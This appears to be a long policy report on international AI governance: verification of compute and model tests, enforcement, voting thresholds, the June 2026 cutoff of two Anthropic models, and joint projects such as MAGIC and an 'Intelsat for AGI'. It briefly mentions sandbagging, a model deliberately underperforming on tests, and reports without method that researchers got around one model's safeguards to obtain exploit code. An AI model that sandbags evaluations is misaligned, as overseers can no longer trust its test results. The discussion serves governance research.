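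**Chip sales and data centres** are the easiest place to start. Governments can compare records of chips made and sold with the chips that inspectors count in declared data centres. A large gap suggests that some chips are elsewhere. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that a state can learn the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power without the rival's help, for example from satellite images. These checks need little new technology. They mainly expose the locations of data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. The main limitation is that counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

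To check the **size of a training run**, inspectors have to find out what the chips did. The chips could log their own work, or separate devices could measure their power use and the data passing between them. Inspectors could then rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match, and check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. This would give the most direct evidence of whether a limit on training is being kept, but it involves the weights, code and data that companies guard most closely.

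Cryptography may be able to protect those secrets. As Lawfare explains it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other receives only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Some recent NVIDIA chips offer a version of this called confidential computing. Two rivals could also build a small computing centre, which both would examine and secure, and run the checks there.

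None of these tools is ready to verify a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break existing versions of confidential computing, and a state might have to trust chips its rival had designed. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about the work done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Such an effort had hardly begun by August 2026, when *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

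**Tests of finished models** can show whether a model will help with a dangerous task, which matters more to most governments than the size of the training run. Testing may reveal the model to the testers and the test questions to the developer, though confidential computing could keep both secret. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. But inspectors can test only the models they know about, and a good score doesn't prove that a model is safe. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open problems. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling further behind what the systems can do.

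**Staff interviews and whistleblowing** need no new technology, and a single honest employee could reveal any kind of violation. According to Coe and Vaynman, outsiders discovered parts of Iraq's nuclear programme and most of its biological one only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Inspectors can't count on such luck, since a small, loyal team may produce no whistleblower and a government can threaten those who might speak. Interviews may also reveal trade secrets unless the questions are narrow. Baker and colleagues think states could use these methods sooner than the technical ones but consider their effectiveness unclear.

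**National intelligence** requires no permission, and states already use it. Spies and intercepted messages could provide evidence about all four claims. The watching state exposes little until it accuses another state of a violation. It may then have to either reveal its sources or ask other countries to take its word. Intelligence can also be badly wrong. American agencies missed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, then concluded in 2002 that the country was still pursuing forbidden weapons, years after it had stopped. They discounted the lack of direct evidence because they knew how well Iraq could hide things.

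Chinese and Western researchers examined the options together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November 2026. Drawing on lessons from past cooperation, they want governments to turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims, and they discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. An outside audit would be an example of oversight, a cryptographic result an example of proof, and monitoring devices in a data centre an example of infrastructure.

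Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as a precedent. Shih and colleagues caution that this could take time with AI, because some mechanisms are much more mature than others and finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. Their paper gives officials a common starting point, though it doesn't commit either government to anything. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

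### How much access each future allows

The methods available to states depend on how much access they allow each other, which differs between scenarios.

| Access | Where it is most likely | What states can check | What they could agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | An arms race | Large data centres, power supplies and public releases, helped by spying and leaks | A ban on releasing certain models |
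| Limited access | A managed rivalry, or a truce after a crisis | Also declared chips, some staff and declared models | Safety tests before release, or a limit on the number of chips |
| Full access | Broad cooperation | Also what the chips compute, and suspicious sites at short notice | A limit on the size of training runs |

Governments might build up access gradually, as they do in CFG's "Multipolar world" story. A state that has been through one round of inspections knows better what the next would reveal.

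Access can also make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre don't need sophisticated sensors to see that it is switched off, so a complete shutdown is technically easier to verify than a rule that allows some training and forbids the rest, though a shutdown is much more expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on methods such as inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again. Treaty drafts such as the one by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) depend heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other, so the quality of these tools affects how much ordinary AI use a treaty of this kind could allow.

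Some other functions are easier to verify than restraint. Harack and colleagues judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources, because international institutions tend to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. Agreements to share chips or knowledge are also verifiable, if the state sharing the chips or knowledge can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on AI weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rated their verifiability as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described in November 2026 is a rule of this kind, so putting it in writing would not make it much easier to check.

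### How AI progress weakens the checks

Most of these methods track compute because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects. The methods become less useful as developers learn to do more with the same chips. If costs fall tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years. Inspectors looking only for billion-dollar projects would miss it. They could lower the threshold, but they would then have to inspect many more companies and universities, and the checks would reveal more secrets unrelated to frontier AI.

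Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think it could cover the most advanced systems, which would give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States could gain more time by also limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, at considerable cost. What an inspectorate achieves would then depend partly on how well governments use the time.

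If developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, inspectors can't concentrate on a few huge buildings. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this will be possible and that algorithms may improve quickly. They still expect verification to be workable, but it would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. More sites would require more inspections, which would create more chances to expose something unrelated to the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, *T* rises and *S* may fall.

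Open models avoid most compute-based checks altogether. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run or adapt it without a large training run for inspectors to notice. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe would not necessarily cover such small-scale use. Inspectors would have to act before publication, by testing the model and checking that the developer followed the rules on release. Such rules would cost Chinese companies more than market share, because those companies also use open releases to make up for weaker chips, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*

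### Is partial verification enough for a partial agreement?

Since full verification is years away, governments have to decide whether to make agreements that they can check only in part. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would avoid this problem by keeping talks between the two countries to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated limits. Such an exchange needs little verification because neither side could cheat much on it, but it also would not limit an AI race.

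Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more ambitious. It proposes checking narrow claims while keeping weights and data private, and combining verification tools with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Amodo develops such tools, so it has an interest in their success. Baker and colleagues agree that narrower claims are easier to verify. A state can more easily show that it used certain chips for a permitted purpose than that it has no other chips.

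Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes starting with companies, which would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety work and customers. Outside auditors would check the reports. But he argues that nearly any restriction on AI research can fail if some compute remains unmonitored. Under a treaty between states, even excellent audits of declared data centres may therefore achieve little if a large undeclared one exists.

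Imprecise measurements are a less serious problem than undetected data centres. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that basic audits of this kind aren't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. Even if the error were six percentage points, a company that reported 20 per cent would be using at most 26, still far below 66. The same error would make an agreed cut from 25 to 20 per cent almost meaningless. States that can measure compute only roughly therefore do better to agree on a few large changes than on many small ones.

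Another partial approach is to check only how companies use finished models. Inspectors would confirm that monitored chips are used only to run permitted models, which could support a pause on all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers this useful but warns against putting most technical and political effort into it. Checking training is harder, but it would let some training continue. If governments develop only the simpler method, they may later find that the only limit on training they can verify is a complete pause, which they won't accept.

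The nuclear test ban shows what a partial agreement can achieve. According to Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban differed in early 1963 only on the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the other's territory. Both went on testing underground for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it didn't end the arms race.

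A ban on releasing models that could help terrorists build weapons might work similarly. States can see releases, and keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists is worthwhile even if secret development continues. An agreement to slow a race depends much more on verification, because a state that suspects its rival of training in secret loses its main reason to hold back.

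## Which functions are most needed when states cooperate?

When states cooperate, standard-setting, enforcement and benefit sharing matter more, and joint development of frontier AI becomes a realistic option. Governments that agree to have common safety rules still have to decide what the rules are and how to change them as AI improves. They will disagree about how many votes each country gets, who may use the best systems and who keeps the income. They also need a policy towards states that don't join, and a way to restrain an institution that might end up controlling the world's most powerful AI. Some other institutions become less urgent, because states that trust each other have less need to prove that an accident wasn't an attack and may admit inspectors without fearing for their secrets.

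### Deeper agreements need more enforcement

Governments keep most of the international agreements they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, argue that this is because many agreements require very little, so high compliance may not mean that friendly states can do without penalties. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper agreement usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier penalty.

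This is because, as noted earlier, cheating is deterred only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty at least equals the gain from cheating.

Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations. A state that skips a required safety report might gain 0.1 points, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough to offset the gain. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model might gain 6 points, so the penalty has to be 12. States could comply perfectly with both rules, but only the second would have changed their behavior much.

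In June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). This commitment is shallow and too vague for any government to break easily, so keeping it will be weak evidence of how well they cooperate.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued against scholars who think that states break agreements mainly because the rules are unclear or because they lack the means to comply. These scholars would rather help states comply than punish them. In the case of AI, a country without experts may fail to test its models properly, and training would solve that. But training won't help with a country whose leading company could earn billions from an unlicensed system. The argument for penalties also assumes that cheating pays, which it doesn't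 in a stag hunt as long as each side trusts the other.

### Who sets the safety threshold, and who can change it?

Many proposals define risky AI by the number of operations used to train it, but they set very different thresholds. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses 10²⁷. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the lowest threshold and a fiftieth of the highest.

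The proposals also disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* predicts that it will rise, so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems and other developers are spared the paperwork. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it to account for better algorithms. Governments will favour a rising threshold if they mainly want to protect their industry, and a falling one if they mainly fear a particular capability.

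A fixed threshold permits more capable models as algorithms improve, so leaving it unchanged loosens the rule over time. If any change requires two-thirds of the votes, members with just over a third can block every reduction. Members could avoid this deadlock by agreeing that the threshold falls automatically unless a large majority votes to stop it. They could also define the threshold by what a model can do, as the treaty in CFG's "Diplomacy" story does, but then they would have to agree on the tests.

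Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds for training runs. Runs above the lower one would need close monitoring, reports and audits, while states would prohibit runs above the higher one by default. Members could then adjust the reporting rules without reopening the argument about the ban.

*International AI Institutions* leaves some questions to later research, including whether such a body should decide by consensus or by simple majority. Consensus would let the state with the most to gain from a large training run veto stricter rules. One vote per country would let a majority without AI companies outlaw an industry that only two or three members have, and those members might then leave. Weighting votes by investment or use is a compromise, but it gives the least say to countries that bear the risks without owning the technology.

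Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks may require a small group of leading or like-minded states to act first, with wider membership where long-term consensus matters more. They say small groups can decide more easily but may struggle to enlist other countries later. Countries that join later have to accept rules that earlier members wrote, often to suit themselves.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

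States without their own frontier AI also have to worry about losing access to it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person. Rasser notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

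The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, says that much weaker models could do the same. The case for guaranteed access doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is right, because any foreign hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 lost it regardless.

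The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order made no exception for the other G7 members (Japan, the UK, Canada, Italy, France and Germany), all American allies that share intelligence with the United States. G7 leaders met in France a few days later. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*, report that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The EU wanted access to Mythos to study its implications. Security experts feared that Mythos could strengthen attacks on banks, but no European bank had received it.

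At a closed lunch during the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nothing binding came of the proposal. On 26 June, the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users around the world regained access the next day.

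This confirmed many allies' fear that Washington could switch off technology they depended on. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes it as another boost to Europe's plans for technological independence. But few countries can afford to build their own frontier models, so most would have to seek a guarantee from those that do.

A guarantee could take several forms. Rasser wants a US agency, set up by law, to review the security of AI models, with a path towards the United States and its allies recognising each other's reviews. That would make American decisions more predictable, but the United States would still make them. A treaty could require governments to give notice and reasons before cutting off access. The strongest guarantee would be physical, such as a copy of the model running in the user's own country. But if a model was found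 to help terrorists make a biological weapon, nobody should have to wait for twenty governments to agree before withdrawing it. States could allow an emergency suspension that applies to everyone and lapses after a few weeks unless members renew it.

### Three designs for a joint project

States could also own frontier AI together instead of negotiating for access to someone else's. Proposals for a joint project range from a laboratory that studies only safety to a single organisation that builds AGI for the world.

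| | Safety laboratory on the CERN model | MAGIC | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Research on making AI safe | Develop advanced AI as the only legal developer | Hire companies to build AGI |
| Members | Leading researchers and engineers from many countries | Possibly the US, China and an initial coalition, with entry open to all states | Nine founding countries, then other countries and large companies |
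| Control | At CERN itself, one vote per member state | Member states together, under a treaty | Votes in proportion to investment |
| Access | Researchers get compute and advanced models | Members share the benefits but not necessarily the models | Members share profits and may buy advanced chips; compliant outsiders get restricted use |
| AI development elsewhere | Continues | Illegal above a compute limit | Large training runs need the project's permission |

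The **safety laboratory** requires the least of states because their companies can go on building AI. This also limits what it can achieve, since those companies would still have to adopt its findings. Ho and colleagues expect a shared project to increase the scale and coordination of safety research. They think it might make AI development safer but wouldn't ease geopolitical pressure.

**MAGIC** would stop competing projects. Members would require cloud companies to block large training runs, keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips to countries that refused to join. Researchers in a closed facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones. They would move to stronger systems only after that, and slowly, stopping if they couldn't show that the next step was safe. Hausenloy and colleagues leave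 aside whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible, which is the hardest part of the plan.

**Intelsat for AGI** is a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation. The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out, despite its central role in making chips, to make that more likely. He concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

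### What happened at Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first worldwide satellite communications system. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

It began as a Cold War project. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. They suggested a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States had the technology to build the system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise create a monopoly serving only rich countries. In 1962, Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other nations.

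The United States kept the negotiations small and avoided the UN because the Soviet Union might cause delays there and developing countries would probably demand one vote each. In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. Members contributed capital and paid for what they used. In return, they got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

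Votes depended on international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so some Europeans had to agree. If members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the 12.5 per cent requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but couldn't block them permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

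Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreements promised a renegotiation, and they expected to be stronger by then. New terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat and made it easier to set up regional systems. Each country also got one vote in a general assembly, while votes on other matters still depended on how much each country used the system.

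The Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat lost business first to national satellites, then to regional ones and finally to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War ended, the United States also had less reason to use satellite services to win over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value, and that the leading state can do better this way than alone. Their case is convincing for allies facing a common rival but weaker for broad cooperation, because the United States shared control largely to compete with the Soviet Union and lost interest when that competition ended.

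Intelsat's renegotiation may be the hardest part to copy. American influence fell in 1973 as other members caught up, and no satellite gave its owner the power to ignore the other members. MacAskill's plan also starts with interim terms, which members would replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then, a country in control of AGI might not need to bargain. American allies have more leverage at the start, because the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, but that leverage weakens once the United States has enough chips.

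### Votes and ownership in an "Intelsat for AGI"

In MacAskill's plan, the United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that follow the project's rules without joining would share 10 per cent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five allies.

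How much the two-thirds vote restrains the United States depends on whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they do, the United States needs almost 15 percentage points from others, which is nearly everything the other founders own. If they don't, and private investors buy the whole 23 per cent, the United States holds 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to pass a major decision alone. The only remaining check would then be the founders' separate vote, which the plan's draft treaty omits. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but these rules determine whether the allies have a veto.

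The allies would also have physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of founders agreed. These measures would protect allies better than a promise of access, although the United States might find a way to disable a shutdown switch on its own territory.

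### Sharing benefits to bring states in

Sharing benefits gives a state something to lose if it breaks the rules. Other members can cut off its access and income, and this threat can supply part of the penalty that a deep agreement requires. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes applying the same idea to hardware, so that countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

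Under MacAskill's plan, countries that stay outside the project but follow the rules would get cheap, restricted use of the models, trade in AI products and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share a 10 per cent stake, with half divided equally among countries and half divided by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion and there were 180 such countries with 7.5 billion people in total, each country would get about $278 million plus $6.67 per inhabitant. That is about $284 per person in a country of one million, but less than $7 in a country of 1.4 billion. India might well object to that formula, while a small island state would have good reason to defend it.

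Members could also share what AI produces while keeping the model secure. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first results to be scientific ones, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Sharing only the results reduces the risk that others will misuse the model. But it gives a country little independence, because whoever runs the model still chooses which problems it works on.

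An inducement works only if states expect to receive it. After June 2026, governments have more reason to doubt an American promise of access. A government also has little reason to comply if members can declare it in breach whenever they like. In MacAskill's plan, members decide by a two-thirds vote whether an outside country is complying, and that country has no vote. An independent appeals panel would make the offer more credible.

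The leading state needs different inducements, because it already has the best AI. MacAskill suggests allies could share the cost, supply researchers and give priority to American chip orders. They could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or build a rival project. He admits that many of these steps look very unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and they might lose all influence. The offer of majority control is therefore probably the plan's main attraction for Washington, though it is also the biggest drawback for other countries.

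### What if the rivalry returns?

A joint project designed for friendly states might have to operate among hostile ones. The safety laboratory would probably last longest, since the leading states could stay in it without giving up their own AI programmes. But its dependence on other people's models would be a weakness. If the laboratory had been using Fable 5 in June 2026, its foreign researchers would have lost access on the day of the order. Governments might also suspect visiting scientists of stealing secrets. The laboratory could still work on older or open models, which would be safer to share but less informative about the latest risks.

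MAGIC would be much harder to establish, because a state that expected to win a race would have to close its best projects and trust an organisation it didn't control. If either the United States or China refused, the ban would restrain only the countries that had joined, and the project would become another competitor. It would probably be a slow one, since safer methods may be less capable and less attractive commercially, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept. A member could also leave after its scientists had learned the project's methods. If MAGIC worked, its benefit might be very large, but its chance of being created, *p*, is tiny in a competitive future.

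Intelsat for AGI is better suited to rivalry because it doesn't require the rival to join. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States wouldn't accept its membership. The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise, to gain a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. He acknowledges that this would speed up AI development, but accepts this because he wants the developer to be able to stop and start.

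China might see the same project as an American weapon. It would face a richer alliance with larger training runs and control over the chip supply, and it would have to trust that alliance to use its lead to proceed cautiously. A similar fear drives China towards war in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario. MacAskill proposes giving compliant countries outside the project a share of the profits, partly to discourage theft, racing and attacks. That may satisfy a country with no hope of building AGI itself, but probably not one that expects to catch up.

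*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a similar project led by the United States and its allies, but one that would start with a pilot and receive more investment only as results came in. The members would later absorb other projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Starting small would reduce the loss if the partnership failed. However, by the time the members approached their adversaries, those states might have spent years building a rival alliance.

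The United States might also leave when the stakes were highest. In June 2026, it cut off its closest allies three days after the models' release. The episode shows how quickly a security concern can override an alliance, though not that the United States would break a treaty, since none prevented the cutoff. A project on the verge of AGI would raise much greater security concerns than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

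### Would one central project be safer?

The best argument for a single project is that it would have no competitors to race. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argues that MAGIC could study how to control very powerful systems without competitive pressure, and that the world would gain democratic oversight of a technology that private companies now control. (Miotti also co-wrote the original MAGIC proposal, so the two papers aren't independent sources of support.) MacAskill adds that a project without competitors could more easily protect its model weights, and that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable.

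However, a single project makes everyone depend on its judgement. If five competing developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. A central project with a 10 per cent chance would be much safer than the five together, but one with a 30 per cent chance would be more dangerous. A government monopoly could be either, because it has more time to be careful but fewer outsiders can find its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and suggest that MAGIC could have up to ten coordinated laboratories, though this would make the project somewhat less secure.

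Concentrated power is a separate danger that remains even if the AI works as intended. Whoever directed the only AGI project might use it to dominate other countries or their own citizens. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to do this than a single country, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This is plausible for abuses by one member against another, but the checks would give much less protection to people outside the coalition, whom all the members might be happy to exploit. How much power is at stake also depends on AGI's effects. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

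A project has a further conflict of interest if it also decides whether anyone else may train a large model. Under MacAskill's plan, members would share the profits of such a project, so they could reject a safe rival to protect their income and cite safety as the reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* assigns oversight to an International AI Agency and development to a separate partnership. This separation would help only if the agency had its own experts and budget, and could stop the partnership's work as well as everyone else's.

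Checks inside the project matter too, since secrecy would keep most outsiders from seeing what it was doing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that a careless project run by the US government could harm national security more than leaving AI to private companies would. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs, and risk thresholds that would force a halt. Auditors would work separately from managers, and employees could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret.

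These measures would be harder to set up in a multinational project. Congress could give an American board its powers, but several governments would have to agree on who appoints an international board's members and whether the board can overrule the largest investor. They would also have to decide which country's courts protect an employee who reports that the project has become dangerous.

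## How do speed, the number of AI powers and the difficulty of safety change the needs?

Equally hostile rivals can need very different institutions. If AI improves slowly, only two countries build the best systems and those systems are easy to control, a hotline and an agreed list of reportable incidents may be enough. The same two governments would need much more if any of those conditions changed. CFG and CIGI built their scenarios partly from variables like these. Holding the level of rivalry fixed and changing the other variables one at a time shows how each affects which institutions are needed.

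### Fast and slow progress

International bodies usually need years to become useful. The IAEA waited forty years for its stronger verification powers. Even Intelsat, which started with few members and postponed some of the hardest questions, did not have its first satellite until three years after COMSAT was founded.

With AI, there may be even less time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep up, members of a treaty limiting training compute would have to cut the limit tenfold about every two years at the low estimate and about every seven months at the high one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that as the limit falls, detecting hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail. Clingendael's *Baseline and trajectory of AI* predicts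 that progress will soon make compute-based risk classes, such as those in the EU's AI Act, useless.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, the IAEA can't update its safety and security guidance as fast as frontier AI advances, and it has no mandate to monitor models that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its traditional work of detecting hidden weapons programmes may also get harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between those who hide such programmes and those who look for them. In its "Limited AI" scenario, the technology that helps with hiding stops improving much. In "Transformative AI", it improves so fast that it removes some of the main obstacles to building a bomb, while inspectors may still be waiting for budgets and approvals.

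Fast progress therefore favours small groups and agreements that governments have drafted before they need them. For example, an article in War on the Rocks proposes that the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach, so they don't have to argue about it during an emergency.

Members can also let a small office act before they vote. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two models three days after their release, which is faster than a council of states is likely to move. But fast decisions can be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a council takes 30 days to suspend a dangerous model and an office takes 2, and that each wrongful suspension by the office does 5 points of harm. If a dangerous model does 1 point of harm a day, the office prevents 28 points whenever it is right, so delegation reduces total harm if more than 15 per cent of alarms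 are real. If the model does only 0.1 points of harm a day, more than 64 per cent of alarms have to be real. Giving the office a milder power than suspension would make its mistakes less harmful, and Rasser argues that the United States needs options between doing nothing and a shutdown.

Speed also affects which steps governments should take first. Barnett sorts the ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind later. Chips that have spread to many small owners are difficult to recover, and a discovery that makes training more efficient is almost impossible to undo. This is a reason to start recording now where chips are, even if governments never agree to limit their use. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting early for that reason. This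 uncertainty also makes it hard to show a sceptical government that waiting another year would be too long.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower path. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which factories took a long time to use well. Companies have to build products around a new capability and reorganise their work, and an AI system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before they trust it with important ones. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

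If this is right, governments have time to consult the countries that will use AI as well as those that build it, to see what goes wrong and to amend the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They list international cooperation, early-warning systems and incident reporting among the measures that would help however AI turns out. They reject policies that limit who can have powerful AI, because a world that relies on a few guarded models is vulnerable if one of them leaks or if attackers find a flaw that works everywhere. On this view, a central project or an inspectorate becomes less valuable, while standards, incident reports and help for countries adopting AI become more valuable.

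Some dangers can develop quickly even when adoption is slow. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can skip the process of organisational change. An AI company can also skip it by using its own models for AI research, and Barnett thinks this could speed up progress sharply. Even if offices and hospitals take decades to change, the world could still need an incident channel that works within hours.

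Kapoor and Narayanan also give reasons to be wary of emergency powers. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking, and a still stronger one if it does more than one of these. An international office that could suspend a model on suspicion would do the first two and perhaps the third. Members could address the third concern by setting the office's powers in a treaty and voting on each suspension afterwards, but that wouldn't address the other two.

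### Two AI powers or many

Two leading states can settle a lot between themselves. Two parties have one relationship to manage, while ten have 45. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two parties and 35 per cent with ten. Barnett thinks the United States and China could currently form the core of an agreement and bring in their allies, but that this would get harder if AI development spread or fewer countries sided with either power. Even a two-power deal would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services, according to the article in War on the Rocks.

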